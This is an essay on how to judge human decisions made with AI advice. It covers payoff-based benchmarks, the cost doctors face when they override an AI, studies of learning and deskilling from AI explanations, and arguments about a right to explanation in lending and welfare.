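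The same exercise would be misleading for sentencing, which Kleinberg and colleagues offer as a contrast. Reoffending is also predictable there, but a sentence serves deterrence and retribution as well, and may depend on remorse. Suppose a judge gives two years to a man who defrauded pensioners and has a 10% chance of reoffending, and six months to a shoplifter with a 60% chance. The judge may have estimated both risks perfectly and given the longer sentence for the more serious crime, but an analyst who counts only reoffending will think the shoplifter should have received it.

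Kleinberg and colleagues checked two payoffs that their score for bail decisions might have left out. Judges may care about racial equity, and the algorithm could have increased disparities even though it did not use race. They found that a suitable release policy could reduce both crime and the share of Black and Hispanic defendants in jail. Judges may care most about violent crime, but the simulated policy reduced every category of crime, including murder, rape and robbery.

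Checks like these are possible only for payoffs that leave a record. Kleinberg and colleagues also trained an algorithm to predict the judges' decisions, and found that releasing defendants in the order it predicted would have worked better than the judges' actual decisions. They suggest that judges react to noise, such as their mood or a defendant's appearance. But a judge would also score worse for releasing a risky defendant who would lose his job if jailed. Kleinberg and colleagues can set such reasons aside because the law excludes them, so their benchmark measures how far judges fall short of the law's aim but can't establish that the aim is right.

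Payoffs can also differ from case to case. Guo and colleagues mention doctors who consider a missed diagnosis worse in some age groups than in others. Suppose a doctor orders further tests above a 5% risk for younger patients and above a 20% risk for older ones. When an AI reports a 10% risk, she tests the young and not the old. An analyst who applies one threshold to everybody will record either overreliance or underreliance in half of her decisions, although she used the AI's figure correctly each time. (Whether she is right to value the two groups differently is an ethical question.)

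### When overriding the AI has a cost of its own

A doctor may also have a personal stake in whether she follows the AI. If she rejects its advice to order a test and the patient turns out to be ill, she may face a complaint or an audit that she would have avoided if the AI had also advised against the test. In *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, McLaughlin and Spiess (2022) model how this kind of stake affects decisions.

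In their model, the doctor combines her own information with the AI's recommendation without error. Let $f$ be the cost of a needless test and $m$ the cost of a missed disease. The patients' interests then require a test whenever the probability of disease is above $f/(f+m)$. If the doctor expects to pay a further cost $b$ for a disease she misses against the AI's advice, she will follow advice to test whenever the probability is above

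$$\frac{f}{f+m+b}$$

Suppose a needless test costs 1, a missed disease costs 4 and the blame costs 5. The threshold falls from 20% to 10%. Consider 100 patients whom the AI recommends for testing and whose risk the doctor puts at 15%:

| | Cost to the patients | Cost as the doctor sees it |
|---|---|---|
| She tests all of them | 85 | 85 |
| She tests none of them | 60 | 135 |

The doctor tests all of them. She relies on the AI too much if the benchmark counts the patients' payoffs, but she chooses well if it counts her own. Training her to interpret the AI's advice wouldn't change her decisions, because she already interprets it correctly. The hospital would have to change what happens to doctors when they override the AI and it goes wrong.

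If the recommendation barely changed her estimate of the risk, then without it she would have tested none of these patients, and they would have been better off. McLaughlin and Spiess prove that in some settings every recommendation policy leads to worse decisions than giving no recommendations. This can't happen to a rational agent with the patients' payoffs.

The model also implies that if people are reluctant to override advice to play safe, the AI should usually give that advice less often. Letting the AI answer "don't know", or withhold its risk score, may also help when it has little to contribute. The doctor then loses some information but can use her own judgement without fear of contradicting the machine. The rational benchmark alone gives a designer no reason to withhold anything.

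McLaughlin and Spiess also give a psychological reason for the extra penalty: people may treat the recommendation as a reference point and feel losses relative to it more strongly. They cite Albright (2023), who found that recommendations change how judges in bail cases weigh risks. A theoretical model can't show how much blame matters in practice. To isolate its effect, an experimenter could tell half of a group of doctors that a review board will see their overrides, and ask all of them for probabilities as well as decisions. If the first half follow the AI more often but give the same probabilities, the difference comes from their payoffs, not their beliefs.

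People can also be blamed for following an AI's advice. A lawyer who files citations that a chatbot made up may suffer more for trusting it than for an ordinary mistake. The model has no penalty for following bad advice, but adding one would make people override the AI too often.

### Conclusions that hold for many payoff functions

Defenders of the standard accept that payoffs are often uncertain. When nobody knows the right payoff function, Jessica Hullman advises researchers to consider a whole class of functions or compare a few plausible ones. For the traveller, the delay-averse and equal-cost rules disagree only when the chance of delay is between 36% and 50%. Under either rule, she should book at 20% and not at 60%, so a researcher who can't choose between the rules can still criticise someone who turns down a flight with a 20% chance of delay.

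Comparisons between AI systems can be robust in the same way. Take the three from the discussion of priors, and suppose that 100 of 1,000 patients have the disease. The table gives the total cost of errors if the hospital makes the best use of each system's verdicts, counting a needless follow-up as 1:

| | A miss costs 5 | A miss costs 20 | A miss costs 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard AI (detects 90%, false alarms 10%) | 140 | 290 | 590 |
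| Cheaper AI (detects 80%, false alarms 20%) | 280 | 580 | 900 |
| Sensitive AI (detects 99%, false alarms 30%) | 275 | 290 | 320 |

The standard AI beats the cheaper one in every column. In the last column, the cheaper AI's verdicts are so unreliable that the hospital does better to follow up everyone. But the sensitive AI does better than the standard one once a miss is more than 20 times as bad as a needless follow-up.

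The reason lies in how far each verdict moves the probability of disease from its starting point of 10%:

| | After an alarm | After an all-clear |
|---|---|---|
| Standard AI | 50% | 1.2% |
| Cheaper AI | 31% | 2.7% |
| Sensitive AI | 27% | 0.2% |

When two AIs each give only two verdicts, one is at least as good as the other for every payoff function exactly when its alarm is at least as convincing and its all-clear is at least as reassuring. The standard AI's alarm is more convincing than the cheaper AI's, and its all-clear is more reassuring, so it is at least as good for every payoff function. Its alarm is also more convincing than the sensitive AI's, but its all-clear is less reassuring. Someone who mostly wants to avoid needless follow-ups will therefore prefer the standard AI, while someone who mostly wants to avoid misses will prefer the sensitive one.

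Most pairs of signals cannot be ranked for all payoffs, because one signal would have to be at least as useful as the other to everyone, from the most cautious person to the most relaxed. *Payoffs-Beliefs Duality and the Value of Information* (2019) explains that Blackwell's theorem ranks one signal above another only if the worse one is a garbled version of the better. An AI designed to catch more disease than its predecessor, but with more false alarms, is not a garbled version of it. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) argues that the lack of a universal ranking is the correct conclusion, not a flaw in the method, because the value of what people learn in medical classification depends on when they would intervene.

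When there are only two states, such as diseased and healthy, it is enough to test payoff functions with a single threshold, since nobody can test them all. Guo and colleagues take this from a result by Hu and Wu. Each single-threshold function rewards a person for being on the right side of some probability $\mu$, such as 36% or 50% for the traveller. A more complicated decision, such as a choice between a cheap ticket, a refundable ticket and no ticket, has several thresholds, and its payoffs amount to a weighted mixture of the simple ones. A signal that is at least as valuable as another at every threshold is therefore at least as valuable in every decision.

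The worst-case value that Guo and colleagues report is the lowest over all these thresholds:

$$\Delta_{\text{robust}} = \min_{\mu \in [0,1]} \left( R_X^{\mu} - R_\varnothing^{\mu} \right)$$

The minimum across all possible thresholds is always zero. Someone with a threshold of 0% follows up every patient whatever the scan shows, so even perfect information has no value to her. The formula is useful only if researchers restrict it to thresholds that people might sensibly hold. They should also compare two signals at each threshold, since the one with the higher minimum may still be worse at some thresholds.

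Choosing a sensible range is often easier than choosing a single payoff function. If a hospital's doctors agree that a miss is between 5 and 15 times as bad as a needless follow-up, they can buy the standard AI without agreeing on an exact figure. If their estimates run from 10 to 50, they need more discussion before they can choose, but they only have to settle whether a miss is more or less than 20 times as bad.

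One conclusion of the bail study holds even if people disagree about payoffs. Judges may release high-risk defendants because they misjudge the risk or because they are reluctant to jail anyone, and their decisions alone don't reveal which. But if only the risk and the harm of jail matter, strict and lenient judges should both jail the riskiest defendants first and differ only in where they stop. Kleinberg and colleagues could test this because defendants in New York come before strict or lenient judges more or less at random. The second most lenient fifth of judges jailed more defendants than the most lenient fifth. All of these additional detentions could have come from the riskiest 12% of defendants, but only a third did.

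No choice of threshold can explain this, so it is much better evidence of misjudged risk than a low detention rate. That inference still depends on jail being equally bad for every defendant. A judge who thinks it worse to jail a single parent than a man without dependants has reason not to detain defendants strictly in order of risk. Varying the threshold accounts for disagreement about how bad one known error is compared with another, but not for a consideration missing from the description of the problem. In radiology, such considerations include what a specialist learns from a case that will help with later ones, and the hospital's duty to give the patient reasons.

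### Does a clear score narrow what people care about?

Adding the missing considerations to the score may create another problem. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen calls it "value capture" when people with rich and varied values adopt a simplified, often numerical, version of them from the institutions around them. A radiologist may care about accuracy, frightened patients and teaching her juniors. If her department publishes a monthly score for payoff lost relative to the benchmark, she may start to care mainly about the score. Critics can therefore object to fixing a clear payoff function even if it is reasonable.

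Hullman and colleagues discuss a version of this objection called "value collapse", the worry that a clear target reduces variation in behaviour in harmful ways. They reply that vague instructions don't preserve people's real values in an experiment, because the answers then vary with participants' guesses about what counts as a good decision.

Hullman argues in a reply to critics that anyone who evaluates decisions relies on some standard, stated or not. This applies to payoffs too. A researcher who reports that people were right 70% of the time has assumed that all errors are equally bad, even if she never wrote down a payoff function. By this argument, critics who think no one can define a good outcome for some decision should stop calling the choices people make in that case good or bad.

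Researchers can also study what people value without grading anyone. Hullman and colleagues suggest using exploratory studies to find out which payoffs matter in a particular setting, then giving those payoffs to participants in a later experiment. A hospital could ask its radiologists and patients how they weigh a missed tumour against an unnecessary biopsy before it calculates anyone's losses.

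This is a good defence of using an explicit score in research, but it only partly answers Nguyen's worry about how a score affects the people judged by it. An unstated assumption in a researcher's analysis may be just as crude as a published target, but the radiologist can't chase a number she never sees. The worry therefore applies most to using the benchmark as a performance target, and it applies equally to accuracy and overreliance rates used that way. A hospital can reduce the risk by using the benchmark to choose and test its AI systems but not to rank its staff.

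## Explanations that teach

In most of the examples so far, an explanation helps, if at all, with the decision it accompanies. An explanation can also affect how well a person decides months later. Suppose two specialists each get 92 of 100 scans right with the help of an AI and its heat maps, and then the AI breaks down. One goes back to getting 70% right, as she did before the AI arrived. The other has learned from the heat maps what to look for and now gets 75% right. An experimenter who scored only their assisted decisions would have found no difference between them.

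Psychologists distinguish performance, what someone can do during practice, from learning, the change that lasts. Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, applies this distinction to AI and points out that one can rise while the other falls. Practice that feels hard because people have to recall an answer or find their own mistakes often produces more durable learning than practice that goes smoothly. The earlier calculation of when to check an AI's advice counted effort only as a drawback. If people also learn through effort, an explanation that saves effort may be less useful than it appears.

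Fok and Weld deliberately limit their argument about verification to AI-advised decisions, setting aside other uses of explanations, such as discovering new knowledge. An explanation that fails their verification test can therefore still teach people something.

### What there is to learn

A person can learn about the task itself, learn when the AI fails, or keep a skill she already has. Each needs a different test:

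| What the specialist gains | How to measure it |
|---|---|
| She reads scans better herself | Test her without the AI before and after, and again weeks later |
| She knows that the AI is weak on scans with artefacts | Give her new cases with advice but no explanation, and see whether she follows right advice more often than wrong advice |
| She can still read scans after years of using the AI | Compare her unaided results before and after, and compare the change with that of colleagues who never used it |

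Most experiments on AI advice give people little chance to learn in which cases the AI fails. In the studies that Berger and colleagues re-analysed, participants typically judged about 30 cases in a single session, without practice or feedback. Of the 10 papers in which some participants got feedback, only 3 examined how their use of the AI changed over time. In the three studies for which Berger and colleagues could obtain case-by-case data, people gradually learned to side with an AI that was better than they were, but only when they had informative signals. The experiments below mostly test learning about the task.

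### Giving the explanation without the answer

In *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?*, Gajos and Mamykina (2022) showed participants pictures of two meals and asked which contained more of a nutrient, such as fat. Each question depended on one fact, for instance that avocados are high in fat. Every fact came up three times, once to test what people already knew, once with some form of help, and once to test what they had learned. The researchers simulated the AI, which was always right.

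Three experiments each used a different kind of AI help. In every experiment, participants also answered some questions without the AI, then either learned only whether they were right or also read the explanation. The scores are the fraction of the possible improvement that people achieved, so someone who goes from 60% to 70% correct scores 0.25.

| Help from the AI | People | Gain with the help | Later gain | Later gain after feedback only | Later gain after feedback and explanation |
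|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation and explanation | 251 | 0.34 | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.33 |
| The same, after the person's own first answer | 268 | 0.39 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.35 |
| Explanation only | 221 | 0.42 | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.32 |

When the AI recommended an answer, people chose better at the time but learned no more than if they had only found out whether they were right. Having them answer first did not help, although the researchers had expected it to make them think harder. The explanations were capable of teaching, because people learned from the same sentences when they read them as feedback. They also learned when the AI gave them the explanation alone, and they had to work out for themselves which meal it favoured. A replication with 300 people had the same result. (The paper also gives the number as 270, but its breakdown by gender adds up to 300.)

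Each kind of help was tested in a separate experiment, so people were not randomly assigned to get the explanation with or without the recommendation. The experiments also had different mixes of paid and unpaid volunteers. The display drew more attention to the explanation when it appeared alone, and the last test came within minutes of the help. People who enjoy hard thinking gained more from the explanation alone than people who don't (0.39 versus 0.26), so this kind of help may widen existing differences.

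Withholding the recommendation also did little harm in this task, because someone who has just read that avocados are a significant source of fat can easily pick the fattier meal. A heat map over a chest X-ray is much less help in reaching a diagnosis, so a radiologist who saw the heat map without a recommendation would probably make more mistakes while she learned.

### Explaining why the likely mistake is wrong

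Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024), in *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, kept the recommendation and changed the explanation. Participants chose the best of seven exercises for fictional people such as Natalie, a 62-year-old who wants to build muscle and become more flexible. The AI suggests pilates for her. A one-sided explanation lists everything in favour of pilates. A *contrastive* explanation compares pilates with resistance training, which many people would choose, and explains that pilates does more for flexibility. To predict mistaken choices like this one, the researchers trained a model on the answers of people who had no help.

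The 628 participants answered 5 questions alone, then 14 with whatever help their group received, then another 5 alone. The simulated AI was right about 71% of the time, while unaided people were right about 30% of the time. These are the results on the last 5 questions, adjusted for the first 5:

| Help on the 14 questions | Correct afterwards, unaided |
|---|---|
| None | 32% |
| One-sided explanation | 39% |
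| Contrast with a randomly chosen exercise | 41% |
| Contrast with the person's own first answer | 43% |
| Contrast with the predicted mistake | 47% |

With the AI's help, people given one-sided explanations were right 58% of the time and people given the predicted contrast were right 56% of the time, which is not a significant difference. An evaluator who looked only at those answers would have seen no reason to prefer the contrast. But without the AI's help, people who had seen the contrast did 8 points better, a significant difference.

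One-sided explanations did not teach significantly more than no help, and contrasts with the person's own answer did not teach significantly more than one-sided explanations. The second result fits poorly with the theory, because a person's own answer should reveal her misconception better than a prediction can. Using the predicted mistake as the contrast had only a marginally significant advantage over using a random exercise (p = 0.09). So the experiment shows that one kind of contrastive explanation can teach, but not that it works by correcting misconceptions.

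The gains over the group without AI may also be somewhat overstated. Buçinca and colleagues excluded people who scored below 20%, but only from the groups that had the AI, which removed some of the weakest participants from one side of the comparison.

People learned about exercise but not when to distrust the AI. Whichever explanation they saw, they accepted between 54% and 59% of the AI's wrong suggestions. On those questions they were right only 14% of the time, compared with 29% for people who had no AI. The contrast was unlikely to help on those questions because it compared the AI's wrong suggestion with an even worse one.

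### Tutors and coding assistants

A language model can explain a subject to a student or do the work for her. Fan describes a trial in which Bastani and colleagues (2025) gave about a thousand high-school students one of two mathematics tutors or no AI. Students whose tutor would supply answers did 48% better on practice problems than students without AI, but 17% worse on a later exam taken without AI. Students whose tutor used the same model but gave hints did 127% better in practice and showed no detectable deficit on the exam. The hints may have prevented the harm, but Fan reports no comparable gain on the exam.

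Fan also describes an experiment by Shen and Tamkin (2026) in which professional software engineers had to learn an unfamiliar programming library. Those who used an AI assistant scored 17% lower on a quiz afterwards and did not finish significantly faster. Engineers who delegated the work to the AI tended to learn less than those who engaged with its output. In trials by Liu and colleagues with 1,222 people, AI help lowered later unaided performance by about 0.42 standard deviations, mostly among people who had asked for solutions rather than hints.

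Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, found a benefit. They gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. Some could use ChatGPT and others could not, but everyone took the tests without it:

| | Without AI access | With AI access | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test straight afterwards | 56.3% | 7.2 points higher | 0.021 |
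| Test a week later | 50.0% | 3.9 points higher | 0.068 |

About 70% of the students who were allowed to use AI did so, most often to have concepts explained. They spent less of their time writing and more of it reading and searching. A week later, the students who had been allowed AI also wrote essays without it that were 0.24 standard deviations better, although the difference was again not statistically significant (p = 0.083).

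The immediate gain is less certain than the estimate of 0.28 standard deviations suggests, because students with AI access broke the rules of the first test more often. Excluding those who admitted it lowers the estimate to 0.15. Nobody broke the rules of the test a week later. Everyone had the same time limit and most used all of it, but a student at home might use the AI to finish early.

Students who had the AI write for them handed in better essays at first, but their advantage had disappeared a week later. They made up only 9% of the AI users, probably fewer than ten people, and they chose to work that way. Weaker or less interested students may be more likely to delegate. The same problem affects *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), a study of logic puzzles. People who had asked for AI help later solved 3.42 items a minute on their own, compared with 3.86 for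 people who had not, but those who asked may have been slower to begin with.

In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026), 111 people played a board game with an AI's help and 100 played without it. The group with help finished with more discs, 27.3 against 21.5 out of 64, but had no reliable advantage in later rounds without the AI. The people who did best with the AI tended to do worse alone. The group that had received help still rated its success in the unaided game more highly than the other group did.

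People's impressions of what they have learned are a poor substitute for a test. In the exercise experiment, how competent participants felt did not correlate with how much they had learned. The students with ChatGPT did better on the test but did not think they knew more.

Records of people's work can mislead in the same way, because two programmers may submit equally good code even if only one could have written it alone. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) follows 10,419 users of a competitive programming site from 2018 to 2025. Users whose style of practice suggested AI use tended to improve more slowly, but this pattern did not appear among those who had been on the rosters of two major contests. Since nobody assigned the programmers a way to practise, the study can't show that AI caused the difference.

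### Doctors who work without the AI again

The best-known evidence on losing a skill concerns AI assistance without explanations, in which software marks suspected polyps on the screen during a colonoscopy. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Budzyń et al., 2025) compares colonoscopies that 19 experienced endoscopists at four centres in Poland did without AI in the three months before the software arrived with those they did without it in the three months after. The share in which the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% of 795 procedures to 22.4% of 648. The 95% confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

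This observational study did not assign some doctors to use AI and others to work without it, so a seasonal change, a different mix of patients or some other trend could explain the fall. It also covers only three months after the software arrived, in one country. The result is a good reason to look for deskilling elsewhere, but it doesn't establish that the AI caused the fall.

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 endoscopists in Norway through 5,013 procedures: before they had the software, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. They counted the procedures in which the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres:

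| | Before | With AI | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The less experienced doctors found more adenomas while they had the AI. After the AI was removed, neither group's results differed significantly from those at the start, so the trial showed neither lasting learning nor deskilling. In the Polish study, the odds of finding an adenoma after the AI was introduced were 0.69 times what they had been before. The intervals for the corresponding ratio in Norway were 0.79 to 1.34 for the less experienced doctors and 0.76 to 1.12 for the experienced ones, so a loss as large as the Polish estimate is unlikely there.

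Pedersen and colleagues suggest that both studies may be right. The Polish doctors worked without the AI on some patients while still using it on others, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it, so any loss of skill may be temporary. But three of the less experienced Norwegian doctors did 25 or fewer procedures in the last phase. Trainees also improve with practice, which could hide such a loss, and there was no group that never used the AI.

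Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) report in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* that doctors who trained with computer-aided detection software later did better on their own than doctors who trained conventionally. The study included only six doctors, so differences in talent could easily account for this. None of the colonoscopy studies tests whether an explanation would help doctors keep their skill.

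### Learning as a payoff that arrives later

A defender of the rational-agent standard can accept all these findings, because a decision problem can include payoffs that come later. Researchers who count only assisted decisions have left out such a payoff, and they can correct this by including it.

Suppose that, for 100 scans, a hospital shows the specialist the AI's explanations but withholds its answers. She gets 88 right, 2 fewer than if she had copied the AI. Her unaided accuracy rises from 70% to 73%. From then on, each scan she reads alone brings an average of 0.03 more correct decisions, so she makes up the loss after

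$$\frac{2}{0.03} \approx 67$$

unaided scans. If researchers stopped after the first 100 scans, they would put the explanation's behavioural value at −2.

With more detail, the total value of a teaching explanation, in correct decisions, is

$$V = \Delta_{\text{now}} + g \sum_t m_t\, r_t$$

where $\Delta_{\text{now}}$ is the immediate gain or loss, $g$ is the initial gain in unaided accuracy, $m_t$ is the number of unaided cases in week $t$, and $r_t$ is the share of the gain that remains by then. The simple calculation sets $\Delta_{\text{now}}$ to −2, $g$ to 0.03 and $r_t$ to 1.

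To use the formula, the hospital has to forecast $m_t$. If the AI is unavailable for 1 scan in 100, the specialist will read about 6,700 scans before she has read 67 without it. At 50 scans a day, that is more than six months of work. If the AI is always available, she never recovers the loss. By contrast, a student preparing for an exam will answer every question that counts without the AI, and a correct answer to a practice problem has almost no value in itself, so assisted accuracy is the wrong thing to measure for her.

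Forgetting can matter just as much. Suppose the specialist loses a tenth of her remaining gain each week. With 10 unaided scans a week, she makes up the 2 lost decisions only in the eleventh week, after more than 100 scans. With 5 a week, her total gain can never exceed 1.5 decisions, so the explanation isn't worth its cost however long she works. (Regular practice might slow the forgetting, which would improve the calculation.)

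Few experimenters have measured how long people retain what an AI taught them. The nutrition and exercise experiments ended the same day they began. Contractor and Reyes estimate that 54% of the gain in test scores remained after a week, but the two results are too uncertain to show that the gain shrank at all. In a study by Barcaui (2025) that Fan cites, 120 people took a surprise test after 45 days, and those who had studied with a chatbot scored 11 percentage points lower than those who had studied traditionally.

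If the averages are accurate, the contrastive explanation in the exercise experiment lowered accuracy by 2 percentage points over 14 questions, a loss of 0.28 correct answers. It then raised accuracy on unaided questions by 8 points, which would make up for the loss within four questions. Both figures are uncertain, and the loss may not be real. But when a teaching explanation lowers accuracy so little, even a short-lived gain can justify it.

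What a person learns about the AI's weaknesses helps her only when she is working with the AI. She may therefore use this knowledge every day, but an update to the AI can suddenly make it worthless.

The formula also adds up gains and losses that fall on different people. The 2 wrong decisions affect patients whose scans she reads now, while later patients get the benefit. Teaching hospitals face the same problem when trainees practise, and they limit the harm by having a senior doctor check their work. A senior doctor could also check her work while she learns from explanations, but this would take up the senior doctor's time.

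### Does understanding have value of its own?

If the AI never breaks down and nobody ever reads a scan alone again, the formula gives a teaching explanation a value of −2. Some people would still say that a specialist who understands what she is looking at has something that a colleague who clicks "accept" lacks.

One possible reason is that understanding is satisfying. Buçinca and colleagues draw on a theory of motivation in which people have a basic need to feel competent, and write that improving a skill is rewarding in itself. A decision theorist can add this satisfaction to the payoff function. But people in Buçinca and colleagues' experiment felt no more competent when they had learned more, so a hospital that wanted only satisfied staff could choose an explanation that is pleasant to read and teaches nothing.

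A bolder claim is that understanding is good even if it brings no pleasure and nobody uses it. Experiments can't settle this, but it helps to ask how many correct decisions one would give up for understanding. In radiology the answer is presumably none, since few patients would accept a higher risk of a missed tumour so that their doctor could understand the image better for its own sake. Chess players, however, still study why a move is good, even though computers have played better than any human for decades and someone who only wanted good moves could copy them. They value the explanation although it will never help them beat the machine, and a payoff function that counted only the quality of the assisted moves would leave out their reason for playing.

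## Explanations for contesting decisions and for accountability

In studies of reliance, the person who reads the explanation also makes the decision. But lenders, employers and welfare offices also explain decisions to people who had no part in making them. A rejected loan applicant may want to know whether the lender made a mistake, and a court or an auditor may want to know whether the lender obeyed the law. None of them has to choose between an AI's answer and their own, so measures of reliance can't show whether the explanation helped them.

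Contestability means that a person affected by a decision can challenge it and have it reviewed. Accountability means that the decision-maker must give reasons for the decision and bear the consequences. A lender can offer one without the other. It might correct every error that customers point out but never tell anyone who was responsible, or it might answer fully to its regulator but ignore customers who challenge its decisions.

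A heat map or a list of influential features is rarely enough for either purpose. The explanation has to contain other things:

| What it must contain | What this makes possible | What a lender might write |
|---|---|---|
| Grounds that someone can dispute | Correcting a mistake | "We recorded your income as €1,400 a month. This loan requires €2,000." |
| What the applicant could change | Qualifying next time | "At this income, we lend up to €6,000." |
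| Who decided, and who can reverse it | Addressing the challenge to the right person | The name of the credit team and of an independent reviewer |
| A record open to checking | Verifying all of this later | The stored application, the version of the model and the rules in force that day |

An explanation can be accurate and still not help a person contest a decision. *Beyond Explanation* (Stewart, 2026) gives the example of a person who learns that her risk score was 0.73. She can't verify the score, find out what would have changed it, or produce evidence against it. Even if she had that evidence, she might have nowhere to appeal, the reviewer might follow no published standard, or the lender might admit the error without correcting her record.

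### Two equally accurate lenders

Suppose two lenders each decide 1,000 applications. Each refuses 400 and makes 920 correct decisions, where a correct decision is lending to someone who will repay or refusing someone who won't. At both lenders, 20 of the 80 mistakes are refusals of good borrowers whose income a clerk typed in wrongly. One lender tells the people it refuses only that their application was unsuccessful. The other also tells them the income it recorded and the minimum it requires.

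One of the 20 applicants earns €2,400 a month, but the clerk entered €1,400. If she applied to the lender that gives reasons, she can see the error, send in a payslip and get the loan. The other lender would give her nothing to dispute. Yet a researcher who scored the original decisions would find both lenders' equally good.

The rational-agent standard can represent the difference if the applicant, not the lender, is the agent. The uncertain state is whether the lender recorded her income correctly, and she can either appeal or accept the refusal. Suppose the loan is worth €1,000 to her, an appeal costs her €60 in time and trouble, and appeals succeed only when the entry is wrong. That is the case for 20 of the 400 refusals, or 5%. Without reasons, an appeal would be worth on average

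$$0.05 \times 1000 - 60 = -10$$

euros, so she does best not to appeal. With reasons, she can check the entry and appeal only if it is wrong, which is worth

$$0.05 \times (1000 - 60) = 47$$

euros on average to each refused applicant.

The explanation would be just as useful to someone who reasons perfectly. The applicant has her payslips but not the lender's file, so the recorded income is new information for her. The ideal agent discussed earlier gained nothing from an explanation because it already had the case and the AI's prediction.

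The value of giving reasons depends on how hard it is to appeal. If an appeal cost only €20, all 400 applicants would benefit on average from appealing without reasons, and each could expect to gain €30. With reasons, the expected gain would be €49, so the reasons would be worth €19 per applicant instead of €47. They would also spare the lender 380 pointless appeals. If the lender allowed no appeals, the reasons would have no value for correcting the error, because the applicant could not act on them.

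If everyone with a wrong entry appeals, the lender that gives reasons ends up with 940 correct decisions, while the other lender stays at 920. So far, this benefit is another omitted payoff, which a researcher can include by scoring the decisions after appeals.

### The case for a right to explanation

In *The Right to Explanation*, the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh (2022) argues that people are entitled to reasons, which makes giving them more than good practice. She bases this entitlement on people's interest in *informed self-advocacy*, the ability to represent their interests and values to decision-makers and to pursue them within an institution. This includes having a say in the rules, planning how to satisfy them, and getting mistakes or unfairness corrected. Josef K., in Kafka's *The Trial*, can do none of these because nobody will tell him what he is charged with or how the process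 works.

Her argument has four main steps:

1. Some institutions hold power over people who can't realistically avoid them. Such institutions are fair and legitimate only if people can advocate for themselves in an informed way.
2. Opaque algorithms and opaque bureaucracies threaten this ability.
3. Explanations protect it better than the alternatives do.
4. Institutions can provide the explanations at a tolerable cost.

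The argument applies to human decisions as well as automated ones, since a caseworker who gives no reasons does the same harm as software that gives none. *Explanation and agency* (2022) also defends treating the two alike. It derives the right from a general moral right to an explanation of choices that significantly affect us and that we don't understand.

The third step needs the most defence, because evidence of wrongdoing might seem to protect people just as well as explanations do. Vredenburgh considers Kyle Behm, who applied for several low-skilled service jobs in 2012 and 2013 and got none of them. A friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest result, on a personality test. Behm had bipolar disorder, and his father, a retired lawyer, filed a discrimination complaint based on that evidence alone. Vredenburgh argues that most people in Behm's position would not have seen that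 the test result was a ground for complaint unless they knew why the employer thought it relevant to the job.

Stewart starts from the opposite worry, that people get explanations but lack evidence. The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different mistakes. Behm needed the employer's reasons to see that the rule itself might be unlawful. The loan applicant doesn't dispute the rule that borrowers must earn €2,000, but she needs to see the income figure the lender applied it to.

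Vredenburgh herself describes a dilemma for the fourth step. A simple explanation may leave out whatever went wrong, while a detailed one tailored to each recipient would cost institutions too much. She answers that people are owed only a high-level description of the relevant rules and the reasons for them, along with free help from experts in using it. For example, a welfare caseworker can tell someone which signature is missing from a form.

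Vredenburgh's best example is an Australian system that sent people notices of welfare debts. It spread each person's yearly income evenly over the fortnights of the year. Suppose a fruit picker earns $2,000 a fortnight for half the year and nothing for the other half, when she claims benefits. The system treats her as having earned $1,000 every fortnight, even when she earned nothing, and may calculate that she owes money. (Vredenburgh writes that the system divided yearly income by 24, but a year has 26 fortnights.) Once people knew about the averaging, they could show that the debts were mistaken without learning anything more about their own files.

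Knowing the rule can also help an applicant spot a wrong entry. If the lender publishes a minimum income of €2,000 and refuses someone who earns €2,400, she can tell that something has gone wrong. This works only if the rule is simple. If a model combines 30 factors into a score, being told that income matters gives her no reason to suspect an error, and she has to see the entry itself. Vredenburgh allows for more personal explanations where a decision greatly affects people's lives, but her main proposal is better suited to exposing bad rules than to finding typing errors.

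### Judging the system by its results instead

Elanor Taylor, a philosopher at Johns Hopkins University, doubts that the right to explanation can deliver what its supporters want. *Explanation and the Right to Explanation* (Taylor, 2023) starts from the idea that an explanation identifies a factor that made a difference. A mortgage lender might truthfully tell an applicant that it refused her because of her short loan history. But to judge whether the decision was fair, she also needs to know whether the lender uses loan history because it is a sign of responsible borrowing or because it goes along with wealth.

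Taylor sees three obstacles to a right to explanation. Nobody may be able to identify which factors made a difference inside a complex model. An automated system has no reasons of its own, so asking it to justify itself is like blaming a tree for dropping a branch on a car. Even if explanations were available, the right would demand far more openness than anyone ever asked of bank managers. She proposes judging automated decisions by their results. If a system consistently favours the rich or hampers social mobility, that is enough reason to object to it, regardless of how it works internally.

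The objection about reasons is weaker than the one about complexity. An algorithm may have no reasons, but the lender that chose to use loan history presumably had some. Taylor accepts that a system may reflect its owner's reasons but replies that companies usually keep those secret too. A legal duty could end that secrecy, but it cannot make an incomprehensible model comprehensible.

Her proposal works well when harm shows up as a pattern. Stewart describes a hiring program that systematically rejected older applicants, which led to a $365,000 settlement with a US regulator in 2023. The combined results revealed this, while a plausible reason in each rejection letter might never have done so. Results reveal much less about the applicant with the wrong income entry. The two lenders have the same original error rate, and the typing errors may not favour any group. An auditor who checked a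 sample of files could discover that clerks make such mistakes, but she would still be without a loan unless the sample included her file. Taylor admits that it is unclear how well a focus on results can protect people's autonomy and ensure fairness.

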